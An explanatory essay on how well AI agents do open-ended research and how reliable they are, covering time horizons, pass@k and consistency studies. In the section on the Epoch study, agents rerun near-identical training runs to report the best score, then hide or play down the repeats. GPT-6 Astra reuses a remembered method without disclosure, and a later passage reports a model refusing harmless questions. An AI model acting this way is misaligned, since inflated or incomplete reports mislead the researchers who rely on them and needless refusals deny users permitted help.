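Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on AI research questions without an answer key in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. Researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data in a table differ from what a model expects. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credits for experiments.

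The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained of poorly motivated experiments, dense writing and conclusions that the evidence didn't support. For example, the agent working on tables tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

The agents did the engineering well. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. The reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

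The agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up when they ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of running better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

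Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and each had already answered the question in another way. The agents also had to submit a paper even when they had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found better data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one. The result was similar, which makes it less likely that the original software caused the poor results. Newer models have come out since, and no one has published the same test on them.

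Epoch AI tried giving an open-ended problem a numerical score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) explain that agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model a single score for each attempt. The human method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program, to give the model more detailed guidance on what to change.

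GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and in the same amount of time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable's method didn't improve performance. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result is weak evidence about what such a model could do.

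Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be 1.5 points above the true value. The transcripts show that both models identified this problem and repeated the runs anyway. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable mentioned them only in passing. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents had no single score to raise.

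The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in one respect. It measures them against a method that human researchers published because it worked, and leaves out the many training methods that people tried and dropped. Even so, newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training couldn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

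Agents did much better at AI research when they could test ideas quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model whose papers got 1 and 2 out of 6. Public benchmarks measured the bad behaviour, and each experiment took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Agents that started with the researchers' ideas did no better than those that didn't.

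### Which tasks are likely to improve

A checkable answer is the clearest predictor of success, but the check also has to take little time and compute. If each experiment takes half an hour, an agent can try 48 ideas a day on one GPU and drop the ones that fail. Developers can also use such checks for reinforcement learning. A checkable answer alone doesn't guarantee success, though. A program can check predictions of what participants chose in gambling experiments, but larger models still failed to predict the choices in several of the experiments.

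How well the training text covers a subject also matters, as both the surveys and the physics problems suggest. A researcher can estimate coverage by asking the model detailed questions about the subject without letting it search. Where coverage is poor, supplying documents may help more than waiting for a larger model trained on much the same web text.

It also helps if developers train for the task. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* gives the example of MATH, a set of competition problems that were extremely hard for language models in the early 2020s. Once scaling had brought the problems within reach, labs added similar material to their training data and scores rose quickly. Developers train less for ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research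 projects, and the best two models averaged 65% on the scoring guide. Hong (2026) tested newer models in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general capability index.

These features tend to occur together, as they do in physics calculations, which have all three, so the studies can't show how much each one contributes. A researcher can still use the features to sort the parts of a project, as in the table below. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, not a measured forecast.

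| Task | Quick, cheap check? | Well covered in text? | Do developers train for it? | Likely gain from newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a published derivation | Often | Yes | Yes | Large, and mostly here already |
| Speeding up a slow simulation program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Piloting a survey in Canada | No, it needs real respondents | Yes | No | Moderate, if post-training doesn't narrow the answers |
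| Piloting a survey in Myanmar | No, it needs real respondents | No | No | Small |
| Deciding whether a failed idea deserves another test | No | Partly | Less than for calculations | Uncertain |

The entries about developers are the most likely to change. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the work by Kirgis and colleagues, raises the possibility that more targeted training could overcome the lack of creativity and judgment. Developers would need a way to score judgment. AI reviewers are an obvious candidate because they found many of the same faults as the human experts, but both papers in that study were bad, so it didn't test whether the reviewers could recognize good research. A reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed to do just as well, and training a model on its scores would teach the model nothing about good research.

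## What reliability means and why long tasks are harder

A model's accuracy is the share of tasks that it gets right. Before leaving a model to work unsupervised, a researcher also needs to know whether it would get the same task right again tomorrow, and how much damage it would do if it didn't. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers certify aircraft and nuclear reactors, and split reliability into four parts:

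- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under identical conditions. The group also counts whether it takes similar steps and costs a similar amount each time.
- **Robustness** is whether performance holds up when a tool fails, a date format changes or someone rewords the instruction. The score is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.
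- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence shows which of its results are likely to be wrong.
- **Bounded harm**, which the group calls safety, is about how bad the failures are. An agent that mislabels a column does less damage than one that deletes the raw data.

They average the first three into one score but report harm separately, because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%.

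Their consistency measure shows how reliability differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If two agents are both 60% accurate on 100 tasks, one might solve the same 60 tasks every time and score 1, while the other succeeds on 60% of its attempts at every task and scores 0.04. A researcher can give the 60 tasks to the first agent and do the other 40 by hand, but has to check everything the second agent produces.

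Rabanser and colleagues describe all four parts as independent of capability. This is true at moderate accuracy, but not when accuracy is close to 100%. An agent with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96 for consistency, because it fails too rarely to be very inconsistent. High enough accuracy therefore brings consistency, at least on the tasks measured. It doesn't limit harm in the same way, since the remaining 1% can still include a failure like the deleted data.

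### One success or every success

Suppose an agent tries to reproduce a published regression six times and gets it right four times. Its estimated pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 4/6, or 67%.

There are 15 ways to pick two of the six attempts. Both attempts fail in one of those pairs and both succeed in six. So pass@2, the chance of at least one success, is 14/15 or 93%, while pass^2, the chance that both succeed, is 6/15 or 40%. Over all six attempts, pass@6 is 100% and pass^6 is zero, and both figures accurately describe the same results.

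The right measure depends on whether failures can be discarded. A mathematician with a proof checker can throw away five bad proofs and keep the good one, so pass@k is appropriate. An economist whose agent updates a dataset every month needs pass^12 to be high, because an error in any month gets into the results. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a pass^12 of only 54%.

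### How errors compound

The same multiplication applies to the steps of a single task. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and one error ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete the task 99% of the time, the agent would need to get 99.99% of steps right.

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s, n = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a benchmark, allows tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument against the view that small gains on short tests mean progress has nearly stopped. The argument also partly answers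 the worry about flat scaling curves, because a small reduction in errors helps a lot on long tasks.

The formula applies only when later steps depend on earlier ones. Labelling 40,000 archive documents takes many steps, but they don't depend on each other, so a 1% error rate would leave 400 wrong labels without making the whole project fail.

Even for dependent steps, the formula often gives the wrong answer, for three reasons.

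An agent can recover from some of its mistakes. If it runs its own code, for example, it sees the error message and can try again. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs none of them completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, only 0.2% of steps fail for good, and it completes 82%.

External checks can help even more. Suppose a researcher divides the 100 steps into ten stages, has a program check each stage, and lets the agent try each one up to three times. A stage of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, so three independent tries almost always include a success, and the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time. This assumes that the check is perfect and that the agent doesn't repeat the same mistake on every try.

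Errors also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the agent never errs on 90 out of 100 tasks and gets 10% of the steps wrong on the other ten. Its average is still 99% per step, but it now completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. Average accuracy per step therefore isn't enough to predict success on long tasks, so researchers need to measure that success directly.

### METR's time horizon

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate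 to task length. In simple symbols, the curve is

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Neither is the time that the agent itself takes, which is usually several times shorter.

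METR's older set of tasks gave unreliable values above 16 hours because it had too few long tasks. In November METR published an update with longer ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure, about 40 hours, is presumably the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure.

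The 80% horizon is much less certain. In August 2025, METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If the best current models have the same ratio, their 80% horizon is about seven hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 26.7 hours for the leading models at the start of September, but Naam reconstructed this from scores on Epoch AI's general capability index rather than measuring it on METR's tasks.

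The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Estimates of very long horizons are also imprecise because there are too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

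A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. When Cotra wrote, METR's set had 19 tasks of over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes but only four reliably, which is roughly 74% for pass@6 and 21% for pass^6. A researcher with a recurring task can therefore learn more by having the model try it six times than by comparing the task's length with the published horizon.

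### From 50% success to 99%

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. (An agent would have to succeed 299 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 99%.) So anyone who wants a 99% horizon has to extrapolate from a model of how agents fail.

The simplest such model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fitted a constant chance of failure for every minute of human work. Success then falls with length as a radioactive substance decays:

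success = 2^(−t/h)

At t = h the agent succeeds half the time, at 2h a quarter of the time, and at 3h an eighth. Solving for t gives the length at any success rate s:

t = h · log₂(1/s)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

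An agent that is 99% reliable on 40-hour tasks would need a 50% horizon 69 times as long as today's, which is about 6.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months. If progress returned to the pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, slightly less than two doublings a year, it would take over three years.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a re-analysis of METR's data which found that failures become less frequent further into a task, for every model tested. The revised formula has one more parameter:

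success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the old model. The fitted values were around 0.6 and hardly changed as language models improved. A k below 1 means that agents do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon than the old model predicts, and worse on shorter ones. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon falls to 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is close to GPT-5's ratio of 0.18. This is a weak check, because GPT-5's two figures come from one fitted curve. The 99% horizon falls to about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, or about two minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

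The table gives the time until a model reaches each success rate on tasks of 40 hours, if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 doublings, 6 months | 2.7 doublings, 10 months |
| 95% | 3.8 doublings, 14 months | 6.3 doublings, 23 months |
| 99% | 6.1 doublings, 22 months | 10.2 doublings, 37 months |

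I would put little weight on the bottom row. Ord points out that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the revised formula and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, which would cut the ten doublings to about six. Ord slightly prefers the revised formula because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. If this also holds at high success rates, a model that reached 99%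 on two-minute tasks would soon reach it on 30-minute tasks, and nearly four of the ten doublings would require little further improvement.

### Whether long runs get worse as they go on

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of agents, from *Research acceleration* (2026), give some independent support for a failure rate that falls as a task goes on. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 46% should have become 21%. With k = 0.6, it should have become 31%. In March, agents finished 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with predictions for the longer tasks of 5% with a constant failure rate and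 11% with k = 0.6. The formula with k = 0.6 is closer both times, but researchers chose which tasks to delegate and may have handed over long ones only when they looked easy.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) seems to contradict this. Mittal ran nine models through 10,664 attempts at artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances or following a chain in which each lookup reveals the next. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concludes that the failure rate rises within a run.

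That average appears to include runs that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't establish the conclusion. After one wrong balance, every later balance is likely to be wrong too, even if the model makes no new mistake. To show a rising failure rate, Mittal would have to measure failures at each step using only the runs that were still correct before that step.

The hidden-chain results are better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four steps, and 87% of the time with eight. A constant failure rate would give 76% at sixteen steps, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 67% to zero. However, all the success rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts at each length. A small Qwen model also did better at sixteen steps (33%) than at four (7%), which compounding errors can't explain.

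The study also has only one author, uses synthetic tasks, and tests old models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. One of its projections doesn't follow from its formula. At the reported average of 61% accuracy per step, the formula gives an eight-step task a 2% chance of success, but Mittal projects 42%. Perhaps Mittal averaged the projections for many strong and weak models instead of projecting from the average, but in that case the 61% figure is not very informative.

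Sinha and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the same question. They gave models both the plan and the facts they needed, so errors could only come from carrying out the steps. The models had to look up numbers for given words and keep a running total. Accuracy per step still fell as the run went on. When the group added mistakes to the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Most of the models Mittal tested don't reason this way, so their steep declines may not apply to current agents.

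The failure rate in METR's data can fall even if failures become more frequent within a run, because METR compares different tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. After five hours, 96% of the attempts still on course are at the easier tasks. The overall failure rate has dropped sharply, although each remaining attempt is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. GPT-5 always succeeds on some two-hour tasks and always fails on others, which suggests that such differences between tasks are large. So a researcher shouldn't assume that an agent that has worked well for three hours will be more dependable in the fourth.

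Trimming the record of what the agent has done so far may make long runs less reliable, even though it seems the obvious remedy. When Mittal shortened that record but kept the number of steps the same, success fell faster with length than it did with the full history. Checking the work along the way is a better idea, because the first error in Mittal's long runs tended to come about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered from it.

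### Test tasks and real work

Time horizons on METR's tasks are much longer than those in ordinary work. OpenAI's agents finished slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, while METR's update reports that the best models finish tasks about a week long. Naam calculates that, for the same models at 80% success, the horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

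Much of this gap comes from differences in what was measured, though Naam takes it as evidence that the famous charts are wrong. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The people who set METR's human times were also new to each task, so a job that took them a week might take an employee who knows the project only a day or two. Some tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated may also have been impossible, since research ideas often don't work.

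The lower figures are probably the better guide for researchers, because research tasks are usually messy and depend on knowledge of the project. If an economist asks an agent to rebuild a dataset from undocumented files, that task is much more like OpenAI's than METR's. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, although its researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

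## Whether newer models are more reliable

Two studies from 2026 measured reliability by making many models repeat the same tasks, and their results appear to disagree. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents released over two years and found that accuracy had risen steeply but reliability only a little. Kelly and colleagues at Google repeatedly asked models easy questions and found large gains in reliability between versions released less than four months apart. Researchers can expect each new model to need less checking if the Google result is typical, but if the Princeton result is typical, the new model will do more of the work and still need about as much checking as before.

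### Fifteen agents from two years of releases

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran the models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and must follow the airline's policy when changing bookings or issuing refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

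Each agent tried each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded every instruction five ways, made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

The agents' reliability improved in some respects and not in others:

- **Broken tools and changed formats** caused most agents little trouble, so newer ones had little room to improve.
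- **Rewording** still caused trouble, especially on GAIA. In Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a list of GAIA scores, the most accurate agent kept only 88% of its usual accuracy on reworded instructions.
- **Calibration** improved clearly, so newer agents' average confidence was closer to their average success rate. Their ability to tell which particular answers were wrong improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.
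- **Rule-breaking** became rarer. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.
- **Consistency** hardly improved. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely.

Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and avoiding harm, but smaller models were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more.

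The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, makes progress look slower than it was. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness because that score is relative to an agent's ordinary accuracy, and this agent had little accuracy to lose. Predictability, which had much more room to improve, ranges from 0.43 to 0.84.

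The preprint made agents look less consistent than they were. Its formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. The published version uses (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts, and gives the first agent 0.36 and the second 0.04. The group also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers, some of which were in online copies of the benchmark. The main finding held after both changes. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

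### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam from questions that people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that test the same skill but change the names, the order of clauses or the picture. About 58% include an image.

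The group asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools, and used the results to estimate pass^4, the chance that four attempts at the same question would all succeed. The estimate for a question is 100% if all six answers were right, 33% if five were, 7% if four were, and zero if fewer were.

The group multiplies the estimates for a family's four questions to get family pass^4, the chance that all 16 attempts succeed. One wrong answer among the 24 collected for a family cuts this score from 100% to 33%. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. It was above 98% for every model, so the models could almost always answer at least one question of each type.

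| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna (a small model) | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

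Opus 5.5 is less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind when all 16 tries must succeed. Opus refused to answer harmless questions 1.6% of the time, which accounts for about four of the 29 points.

Other studies have found that a single run can hide large differences. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one set in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three, though their first-run scores were too close to tell the two models apart. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run, so a researcher who tested each model only once could easily have chosen one of them.

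People also make mistakes on easy questions. Four people answered each original question with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, typically in about a minute, and 90.8% of their answers were right. GPT-6.2 Astra does better on one try. The human figure is also inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved. Before that filter and a later quality check, people got 80.3% right. Nobody asked the same person all four versions of a question several times, so there is no human figure to compare with Astra's 92.4%.

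### Errors stick to particular questions

If each attempt were independent, with a 97.8% chance of success, GPT-6.2 Astra would get 16 in a row right 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time. For Opus 5.5, the expected rate is 0.912¹⁶ ≈ 23%, and the actual rate was 63.0%. The errors must therefore cluster, with many in a few families and none in most of the others.

Most of the clustering happens within single questions, which the models tend to get right every time or wrong every time. If four attempts at a question were independent, all four would succeed 91% of the time for Astra and 69% for Opus. The observed figures are 97.5% and 87.8%.

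Failures cluster much less among the four questions of a family. If success on one question were independent of success on its variants, the family scores would be about 0.975⁴ ≈ 90% for Astra and 0.878⁴ ≈ 59% for Opus, only a little below their actual scores. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed question.

A model may count overlapping keys correctly in three pictures and then miscount those in a fourth six times in a row. This is surprising if we think of errors as missing skills, because a person who can't count overlapping keys in one picture will probably struggle with the next. So a researcher who wants to know whether a model can read a certain type of chart should test it on many charts of that type, because repeated tests on one chart reveal little about the others.

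A model from another company isn't an independent check either, since different models often fail on the same version of a question. In one set of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong at least once, and they failed it in 78 of 108 attempts. They failed the other three versions only 11 times in total.

### Gains from one version to the next

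Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, accuracy on one try rose only from 96.8% to 97.8%, but the share of families in which all 16 attempts succeed rose from 83.4% to 92.4%. Claude Fable improved more on both measures between versions 5.1 and 5.2, from 85.7% to 93.4% on one try and from 49.7% to 73.7% on all 16.

Both Astra models answer about 98% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts. The newer one improved mainly by becoming much more consistent on questions that GPT-6 Astra answered correctly only some of the time. The gap between the share of questions answered correctly at least once and the share answered correctly every time shrank from 3.1 points to 0.4. Fable also became more consistent, and it solved more questions at least once.

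When a model is more consistent, a researcher who gets a wrong answer is less likely to get a correct one by asking again. When GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer, there was about a 63% chance that three more attempts would all be wrong too (2.0/3.2, from the error rates in the table). For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was about 95%.

Suppose a researcher asks each question four times and checks by hand whenever the answers differ. With either Astra model, all four answers will be wrong on about 2% of questions, and the check will miss those errors if the wrong answers match. The newer model saves work because its answers differ far less often, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors this method misses. When nearly all of a model's remaining errors are repeatable, agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is right.

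### More reasoning helps with text and much less with images

Most models in the exam can use more or less computation to reason before they answer, and extra reasoning mainly made them more consistent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 attempts right in 63.1% of families at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3% to 67.6%. Some models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, did about equally well at both settings.

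The gains depended heavily on the kind of question. Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, such as sorting a list or reversing a word, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 57.2% to 98.3% on mathematics and procedures and from 83.7% to 90.2% on vision. Averaged over the 18 models, more effort added 28.5 points on questions with strict formatting rules but only 1.9 on counting objects and 5.7 on reading text in images.

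A likely reason is that reasoning lets a model check steps it has written down, but if it misreads a picture at the start, further reasoning may just repeat the misreading. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the most common were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects.

Someone who uses a model on text, for example to reformat references or apply a coding rule, should check the effort setting before concluding that the model is unreliable. A historian who uses one to read photographs of letters shouldn't expect a higher setting to fix most of the errors, and should plan to have people check the readings. People are well suited to this check because they did best on the vision questions, where models did worst.

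### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two measures differ most in what counts as reliable. Rabanser's consistency score is as high for a model that always fails as for one that always succeeds, whereas the exam gives credit only for success. The table shows a hypothetical series of models on one task.

| Model | Success rate | Consistency score | Chance of four successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
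| First | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Second | 50% | 0.00 | 6% |
| Third | 90% | 0.64 | 66% |
| Fourth | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

Reliability rises throughout by the exam's standard, but by Rabanser's it drops sharply and then only partly recovers, leaving the third model less consistent than the first. Some of the smaller models' advantage probably arises because a small model can score well for consistency on a hard benchmark by failing the same tasks every time. On the exam's easy questions, small models were far less consistent than large ones. GPT-6 Luna had a 24.5-point gap between succeeding at least once in four tries and succeeding every time, compared with 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra.

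The effect is visible in the GAIA scores, where an agent with 12.9% accuracy and one with 79.2% both score 0.84 for consistency. We can convert that score into one that counts only success. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the average of p² over all tasks, which is roughly the chance of succeeding twice in a row, is

accuracy − (1 − consistency)/4

This gives 9% for the weak agent and 75% for the strong one. Any researcher who needs a task done twice would prefer the strong agent, although the two are equally consistent.

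From OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, while consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. By the same conversion, the chance of two successes in a row rose from about 55% to 75%, slightly more than accuracy did.

In Rabanser's result, GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.829 is what an agent would get if it were perfectly predictable on 83% of tasks and succeeded half the time on the other 17%. For GPT-5.2, the unpredictable share would be about 21%. So GPT-5.5 solved many more tasks, but the share of tasks with unpredictable outcomes hardly shrank. As models improve, they seem to master tasks on which they used to be inconsistent and become inconsistent on harder ones that they used to fail every time.

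This also fits the exam. Its questions stay the same, so a good enough model can answer them all reliably, as GPT-6.2 Astra nearly does. But researchers usually give a better model harder work, which keeps their tasks in the uncertain range, where the model succeeds only sometimes. Reliability should rise quickly for someone who uses each new model for the same routine job, such as putting dates into one format, but someone who always delegates the hardest task that the model can sometimes do may not notice any improvement.

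The studies also cover different periods. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested are among the oldest in the exam's full results. One of these models, GPT-5.5, got all 16 attempts right in only 51.7% of families. Much of the improvement that Kelly and colleagues found came later, so the studies don't conflict over it. The Princeton study includes no model from GPT-6.2 Astra's generation, so we don't know whether Astra would show the same improvement on GAIA.

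Comparisons between old and new models on the exam are also biased in favour of the new ones. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed it at least once in four attempts. They chose the variants in a similar way with seven models. If two equally good models each failed a different 10% of questions, then on a test made up only of the questions the first model failed, the first would score zero and the second might score close to 100%. The exam's selection was much less extreme, but it still puts the older models at a disadvantage.

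The bias can't explain the gains between the two Astra models or the two Fables, because all four came out after the group had finished writing questions. Nor does it explain all of the rise since GPT-5.5. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol was not used to select questions, yet it scored 54.2%, hardly better than GPT-5.5, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.1%. (GPT-5.6 Sol may share many of GPT-5.5's blind spots, so this is only a partial check.)

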